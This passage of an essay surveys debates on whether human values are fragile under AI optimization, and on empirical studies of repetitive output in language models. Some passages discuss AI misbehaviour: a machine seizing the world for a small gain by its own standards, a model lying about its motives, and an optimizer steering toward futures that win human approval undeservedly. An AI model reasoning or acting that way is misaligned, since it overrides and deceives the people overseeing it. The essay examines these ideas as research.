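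Cross and colleagues also consider machines whose values agree with ours about almost every possible state of the world. Suppose a machine controls two railway switches, which have four possible combinations of settings. It gives three of them the same scores as people do, but gives the fourth, which makes two trains crash, the highest score, so it will always choose the crash. In a world that varies continuously, a machine like this is always possible, however rarely its values disagree with ours, because it could give the worst state a very high score and still agree with us almost everywhere else.

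These results prove that disastrous goals can pass a test, but they don't show how likely training is to produce such goals. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* acknowledges this, and also that its construction for the continuous case isn't particularly natural.

A machine is much safer if its scores are close to ours for every possible future, not just for almost all of them. If every score is within 0.05 of the true value, the future it scores highest is worth at most 0.1 less than the best one, because the first score can be at most 0.05 too high and the second at most 0.05 too low. But a mind can have nearly all of the human values and still not meet this condition. The mind without boredom would agree with us about nearly every ordinary life, but if Yudkowsky is right, it gives the replay a score close to 1 when the true value is close to 0.

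### How much optimization is too much

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which the danger comes from optimizing too hard. A text generator can give three answers, and a flawed measure scores them.

| Answer | How often the generator gives it | True quality | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49 per cent | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49 per cent | 0.6 | 0.48 |
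| Third | 2 per cent | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The measure is right about the two common answers, but it ranks the rare bad answer highest. Without any optimization, the average quality is about 0.74. A generator that maximizes the measure always gives the rare third answer, which has a quality of 0.4. A more cautious generator that chose at random from the top-scoring half of its usual answers would give the first answer 96 per cent of the time, and its average quality would be 0.88.

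Machines that choose in this cautious way are called quantilizers, and Cross and colleagues suggest them as an alternative to maximizers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly argues that a sufficiently capable maximizer will cause a catastrophe unless its goal contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want, but that a less capable one can do some good with very little information.

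*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes the claim that every wrong goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimization from the claim that there is one level at which all wrong goals are dangerous. The first could be true even if some goals stayed safe until a machine was far more powerful than anything people will ever build.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks disputes about fragility often go wrong because people ignore the optimization process. In his view, fragility measures how much a change in an agent's motives would change the value of the outcome, given how those motives shape the future. A slightly wrong goal may be disastrous in a maximizer that nobody can correct, but do little harm in a quantilizer or in a system that asks permission before doing anything irreversible. Two people who agree completely about human values can therefore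 still disagree about fragility if they have different kinds of AI in mind.

John Wentworth replied that it would be more useful to study human values separately from any particular machine. He proposed asking which kinds of small change to a set of values would ruin the best outcome, then checking whether a given scenario involves such changes. The definition of "small" matters because two ideas that seem close to a person could be far apart in an AI's representation of the world. The two proposals are compatible, since the replay's worth can be judged without reference to a machine, and studying the machine is still necessary to predict whether it would ever produce the replay if it lacked boredom.

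Carlsmith (2024) defines value fragility more generally, for any two agents whose values still differ slightly after reflection. Values are fragile if a future that one agent optimizes very intensely will, by default, be worth little to the other. He distinguishes this from the claim that agents who start out slightly different will still differ after reflection. Both would have to be true for most people to dislike each other's ideal futures. Carlsmith suspects the second claim is false, since slightly different versions of the same person would often end up with the same values.

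He also gives some exceptions to fragility. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be fully satisfied with the future a paperclip maximizer creates, though the maximizer wouldn't be satisfied with a future that contains only one paperclip. People who care only about preventing suffering may not mind a universe of paperclips, because paperclips don't suffer. Fragility can fail, too, if one agent cares a little about what the other wants. A machine that was content with most of a galaxy could give the rest to beings who get bored, without needing to get bored itself.

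Carlsmith also questions how much the argument for AI danger depends on fragility. If a machine could take over the world very easily, it might do so for a 1 per cent improvement by its own standards, even if human and machine values were nearly the same. Fragility matters more when a takeover would be risky, because a machine would have much more to gain from trying if a human future were nearly worthless by its standards.

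### How narrow the target is

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if humanity survives and becomes rich, only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than half as much as the best feasible one. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little suffering. It could still have a serious flaw that nobody living there noticed, such as being far too small or mistreating conscious software. A different society might consist almost entirely of identical lives, each as good as possible for the person living it. If diversity is important, that society would lose almost all of its value.

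They also argue that most plausible theories of value are "fussy", meaning that very few futures count as mostly great under them. Under one large group of these theories, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect civilization that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, a civilization would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way, because the best uses are probably far better than most others.

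Other theories put an upper limit on value, but many of these are fussy too. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably so small that extra resources still add value at a nearly constant rate. If it applies only to humanity's contribution, a lot depends on how the theory treats bad things. Suppose good and bad things have separate limits of the same size, and one solar system of happy people gets halfway to the upper limit. Then one solar system of misery gets halfway to the lower limit, and prevents a civilization spread over billions of galaxies from being mostly great.

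Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument fails for theories that subtract the bad from the good and then apply a fairly low limit to humanity's contribution. On such theories, many different futures are nearly as good as the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these theories are implausible, partly because a tiny change can have an enormous effect. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of happiness, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

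This case for a narrow target gives little support to Yudkowsky's view of repetition. If value grows in proportion to resources, and each region's value doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere, the best future consists of the most valuable use of a given amount of resources, repeated as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill say the repeated unit could be a planet with a very long history or a brief experience of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. The first would have plenty of variety within each copy, but the second would be almost exactly the future Yudkowsky fears, so a theory can set a very narrow target and still imply that repetition is best.

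A narrow target also doesn't have to be hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers try to build them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale is relative, so a future worth "almost nothing" is worth little compared with the best one. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best one could still be far better than the present world, and that its joy and discovery would be real. The replay could likewise be worth a tiny fraction of what was possible and still contain more happiness than all of human history.

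## Whether trained AI systems leave parts of human value out

The future would lose novelty only if somebody built a powerful machine whose goals left it out. In 2009 Yudkowsky pictured people writing human values into a machine and forgetting one. Today's language models get most of their information about values differently. Developers train them to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which includes many complaints about boredom, and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers.

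Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, objected in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019) that the usual examples of fragile value involve somebody writing a definition and leaving out boredom or consciousness. She compared this to describing a face in words and forgetting to mention nostrils. A program that learns about faces from photographs also makes mistakes, but the faces it generates usually have nostrils. She expected a system that learned about human flourishing from many examples to make similarly mild mistakes.

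Grace wasn't sure that a written description would have to fail so badly either. The examples of failure come from writers who spend an hour imagining how a careless person might go wrong. She thought a hundred people who spent a hundred years writing one might get fairly close, though she agreed that neither method would capture human values exactly.

Image generators have drawn some parts of the body less reliably than nostrils. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* discusses a system that made attractive landscapes but drew deformed hands with the wrong number of fingers. One participant replied that the landscapes were just as bad, but that people are worse at noticing what is wrong with a landscape. This matters for Grace's comparison because people are extremely good at recognizing faces but have no practice at recognizing good galactic civilizations. They could therefore approve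 of a learned picture of the future that lacked something they would miss if they lived there.

### The most face-like image

Nate Soares replied to Grace that he would be impressed when the picture with the highest possible score for looking like a face also looked human. In the face programs she had in mind, a generator turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator scores how real each picture looks. To get a face, a user gives the generator new random numbers, and the resulting picture is usually convincing. If the user instead searched all possible pictures for the one the discriminator scored highest, the result would probably be grotesque. Older programs that searched in roughly this way produced nightmarish images.

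Several readers with machine learning experience objected that nobody makes faces like that. One of them set all the generator's random inputs to zero, the most probable point in their range, and got an ordinary human face. Another reader replied that this was the wrong test, because someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one.

The same reader added that the most probable essay under a language model would be a single word or, after a correction for length, one word repeated until the model reached its length limit. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these numbers. Each further word multiplies the total by something less than 1, which favors very short texts. Taking the *n*-th root of the probability of an *n*-word text corrects for this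 by giving a kind of average per word. Suppose this average is 0.2 for an ordinary paragraph. Once a word has occurred many times in a row, the model may give another repetition a probability of 0.99, so a long enough run of that word has a higher average than any ordinary paragraph.

A biased coin has the same property. If it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, though the chance of getting it is about one in 10²². Nearly every sequence of actual tosses contains around 60 heads, in no obvious order.

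The repeated word looks like Yudkowsky's replay, but it is evidence about a way of extracting text from a model, not about the model's goals. Sampling from the same model produces varied prose. Still, the result shows that a system can learn the variety in human writing and yet produce pure repetition when someone searches for its highest-scoring output. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about AIs that act roughly as people do than about AIs that search for whatever scores highest on a learned measure.

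Some systems combine the two, with one part that keeps the output realistic and another that pushes it towards a higher score. A defender of Grace's comparison thought future AIs might plan like this. He had noticed that giving the second part more weight in existing planning programs makes the plans score higher but also makes them less realistic. His opponent replied that staying close to the familiar works for faces because the training pictures are full of them, and predicted that a program trained on every kind of picture except faces would struggle to draw a good one, even if a separate scorer recognized faces well. He also thought most good futures would look very strange to us, which is a prediction of fun theory as well. To reach those futures, a system would have to move far from its examples and rely on scores nobody had checked in such unfamiliar conditions.

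Grace's other doubt was about permanence. If an AI gains influence gradually, people can keep correcting it, and the result depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. Suppose an AI's share of important decisions doubles every year, and people remove half of the remaining error in its values every year. Then the damage, measured as the share multiplied by the error, stays constant, and faster correction would shrink it. Grace noted that the world already contains corporations and political processes that don't share broad human values, and that laws and social pressure keep them more or less in check. Turner's point that fragility depends on the whole process, not only on the machine's goal, supports her.

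Even if slightly wrong values became permanent, she thought people today might recognize the outcome as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one. One of her readers doubted this because he expected any maximizer to find and exploit the flaws in its model of human morality.

### Knowing what people value

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was evidence against part of the older argument. He distinguished an AI that merely understands human values, and may keep quiet or lie about them, from one that gives people a function for judging how good an outcome is. He thought GPT-4 came close to the second. If someone describes an outcome and asks whether it is good, GPT-4 usually gives a sensible answer, nearly as reliable as an average person's. Developers could use such answers to train other systems.

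Barnett claimed that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected two difficulties, stating what people value and getting a machine to pursue it, and that the first had turned out easier than they expected. He was careful not to claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He read the story of the Outcome Pump as an illustration of the first difficulty. The man in the wheelchair can't fit all his ordinary judgements into a wish, and a language model already makes most of those judgements. In a 2017 talk, Soares used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional portrayal of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail at tasks like filling the cauldron.

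Soares and others replied that they had always expected a clever machine to understand people and had thought the hard part was making it care. Their earlier writing supports both sides. In the abstract of his paper on value learning, Soares warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. But he also wrote in the paper that extracting human preferences safely from a model of a human would not be easy. In 2008 Yudkowsky called the real problem one of communication, because no set of training examples could fully convey a category like "good". Two years later he praised someone else's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. If so, machines would understand people only when it was almost too late to use that understanding. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of theirs, has since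 acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't foresee such good language models so early.

Barnett's argument bears more on the complexity of human value than on its fragility. When a reader raised the difference, Barnett said he was making no claim about fragility, and that an AI with every human value except an objection to murder could be catastrophic. Even on complexity, one reader thought GPT-4 proved little. He estimated that it is about a thousand times as large as the human genome, and argued that if the source of human values fits in our genes, it is no surprise that GPT-4 has room for them. He thought a very small model that judged as well as people do would be more surprising.

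A language model trained on Yudkowsky's essays and thousands of novels can now explain why people would hate his imagined future without boredom, in which a single optimized experience repeats over and over. If developers used the model's judgements to score possible futures, the scoring wouldn't omit novelty merely because someone forgot to specify it.

Soares also replied that being able to answer moral dilemmas sensibly isn't enough to identify what is worth pursuing with enormous power. People can judge only the cases they understand, and a powerful optimizer would look for futures that win their approval without deserving it. Barnett asked what ordinary people could do here that language models couldn't. Soares answered that ordinary people can't do it directly either, although careful ones might do it indirectly, for example by asking a machine to work out what humanity would want on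 reflection. As a test, he suggested training models only on writing from before 1990 and asking them what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the upcoming models of the time to propose an indirect scheme of this kind.

Another reader thought the two sides were using "human values" in different senses, with Barnett meaning what people say when asked and his critics meaning what people would conclude after very long reflection. Fun theory appeals to the second sense, so a model could describe people's present tastes perfectly and still be a poor guide to how much novelty they would want after that reflection.

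The other reply was that understanding a value is different from being motivated by it. A historian can explain why a duellist thought his honour was worth dying for, and feel no wish to fight anyone. Similarly, a machine could predict everything people say about boredom and have no preference of its own for variety. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, accepts that GPT-4 might merely predict human morality, or even lie about its motives. He finds it more plausible that its good behaviour carries over to new situations much as a decent person's would, but adds that this doesn't immediately show that smarter AIs will be easy to align.

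This question is hard to settle by argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book had no standard argument to respond to. It would help to know whether trained systems favour variety when nobody is asking them about it.

### Fifty metaphors about time

The experiments on current language models test chatbots, mostly by collecting answers to requests. None tests a mind free to shape the future. Repetition in the answers could come from the software that picks words using the model's probabilities, or from what the model learned to write in training, and neither is the same as the system's goals.

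The largest study is by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, who took 100 open-ended requests based on things real users had asked chatbots. They put each request to 25 models 50 times. To measure how similar two answers were, they used a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. If **a** and **b** are the lists for two answers, their similarity is

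(**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company gave a social media page about wealth and self-help exactly the same motto.

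Part of this may be due to the sampling software. Jiang and colleagues used a common setting that drops the least likely next words, which together make up about a tenth of the probability, so some unusual ideas could never appear. They also tried a method designed to increase variety, and 61.2 per cent of pairs were still above 0.8. They concluded that better sampling would help but that developers should also change how they train models.

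Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* compared it with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is about 0.11, but any two answers to the same request share a subject and a style. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of them also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is some real sameness, but less than the first comparison suggests.

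Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the best-known example, in which the models wrote a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to record what each answer compared time to, both in their own collection and in one that Jiang and colleagues had shared.

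| Time compared to | New collection, 750 answers from 15 models | Original researchers' collection, 2,150 answers from 43 models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5 per cent | 90.2 per cent |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| A weaver | 13.6 per cent | 3.3 per cent |

The first column adds up to more than 100 because some answers offered several metaphors. Rivers dominate both collections, followed by many rarer metaphors. Of the twelve subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time also drew some of the least varied answers.

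Neither group knows how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that keeps doing it may be copying us faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

More fundamentally, these results provide little evidence about boredom because the model gave each of the 50 answers in a separate run, with no record of the other 49. A person who lost all memory of the question after every answer might also say "river" fifty times, even if they were as prone to boredom as anyone else. The results are more relevant to a future with many copies of one system. If a million copies each chose what to do without regard to the others, most of them might choose the same thing, and that future would be monotonous even if no copy ever repeated itself.

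### Why training might favour the familiar

One explanation for the sameness, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that people who rate answers tend to prefer text that seems typical, so training on their ratings makes typical answers more common. Suppose a model has three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. If training squares these shares and rescales them to total 100, they become 78, 20 and 2 per cent. If it does this again, the first joke gets 94 per cent and the third less than 0.1 per cent.

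People don't want to hear the same joke forever, but a rater who sees one joke, or two side by side, can't tell that the model has told it to a thousand other people. The dislike of repetition concerns a whole series of experiences, so ratings of single answers hardly convey it. Learned values can therefore lack something that nobody forgot, because the examples may never show it even though everyone who supplied them cares about it. This failure is limited, because the same model was also trained on plenty of writing about boredom. It still weakens Grace's comparison, because every photograph of a face from the front shows the nostrils, whereas ratings of single answers can miss the dislike of repetition.

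Jiang and colleagues found a related problem after collecting 31,250 human judgements of answers, from 25 people per example. The programs that developers use to score answers matched people's ratings less closely where individual tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. A program that applies one standard of quality for everyone will tend to undervalue answers that only some people love.

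Models often retain the variety that training suppresses. "Verbalized sampling", a technique from 2025, recovers it by asking a model for several answers at once, along with the probability of each, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Asking for the probabilities may not be important, because in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) a plain request for many answers did about as well. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers and a version with probabilities covered 87.2 per cent. When the researchers put the request in the model's standing instructions instead, the figures were 76.3 and 77.6 per cent. When a model writes a list, it can take its earlier answers into account, which was impossible in the 50 separate runs.

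Rewording a request also changes the results. Schaeffer and colleagues told models that they were poets known for startling imagery, or asked them to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4, which could easily have been chance. So models will spread their answers more widely when asked, but it isn't clear that they have many more ideas to offer. In all these cases users or researchers asked for the variety, so the results don't show whether models would seek it for themselves.

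### Two copies of Claude in conversation

The nearest thing to a replay in a real system came from conversations without a task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in 2025, describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a condition that Claude's conversations with itself drift into and then stay in. According to *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a discussion of these findings, nearly all open-ended conversations between two copies reached this state. In its sample transcript, the copies thank each other, announce that words have dissolved, and finally exchange little except "[Perfect stillness]". Jake Eaton, who interviewed Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, compared the state to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism and thought it looked like the result of a feedback loop.

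A slight tendency is enough to start a loop like that. If each reply were 10 per cent more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about seventeen times as effusive as the start. Two people would probably change the subject long before that, because one of them would get bored or embarrassed. In the sample, neither copy of Claude changed the subject. This is some evidence that the model had nothing that worked like boredom in that situation. Missing memory could explain the results of the metaphor experiments, but it can't explain this one, because each copy had access to the whole conversation.

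Claude's drift towards bliss in conversation is weaker evidence that Claude wants bliss. One commenter distinguished between Claude describing a state as joyful and Claude trying to steer a conversation towards it. The commenter suspected that when Claude chooses between tasks, it shows no strong preference for bliss and favours tasks like writing instructions for a cheap water filter for disaster areas. A mind that wanted endless bliss above all would presumably choose it when it had the chance. The drift could be a habit left over from training that shows up only when nothing interrupts it.

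Anthropic also studied which tasks Claude Opus 4 prefers and when it ends conversations with simulated users. Choices like these are better evidence of a system's preferences than its remarks about itself, because they affect what it does next. They could still reflect training to look helpful, since a model may pick the water filter task because it has learned that a good assistant would.

### What models report about themselves

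Researchers can also ask a model what it likes, but the answers are hard to interpret. A model trained on human writing, including many complaints about dull jobs, could repeat those complaints without being bored. Another might deny being bored because its developers rewarded cheerful answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, thinks the second problem affected Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model that seemed to have learned how to answer questions about its welfare. He reports that Anthropic is investigating.

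The answers also depend on what else the model has just read. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that when Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that its interests matter morally, it estimated 41 per cent. After it received internal documents and a draft of its own system card, the estimate fell to between 15 and 35 per cent. This isn't necessarily a fault, since new information is a good reason to change an estimate. But someone who asks a model whether it minds repetitive work should expect the reply to vary in the same way.

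Researchers can partly check a model's stated preferences by measuring its internal activity. They can train a probe, a simple formula that detects when that activity represents a particular emotion. *Model Welfare*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the preferences the model expressed were correlated with what such probes detected, which makes it less likely that those preferences are only words. However, a model also has to represent boredom to write a convincing bored character, so a probe can detect boredom in a system that isn't bored.

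A better test would resemble Geana's experiment, in which students gave up a dollar or two to leave games they could learn nothing more from. Researchers could give a model a long series of tasks, let it leave any of them by giving up a few points, and never mention boredom. If it regularly gave up points to leave tasks it had mastered, even when the next task was no more useful to anyone, variety would be influencing its choices as well as its words. The model might still have picked up the habit by imitating people, but people don't choose their taste for novelty either.
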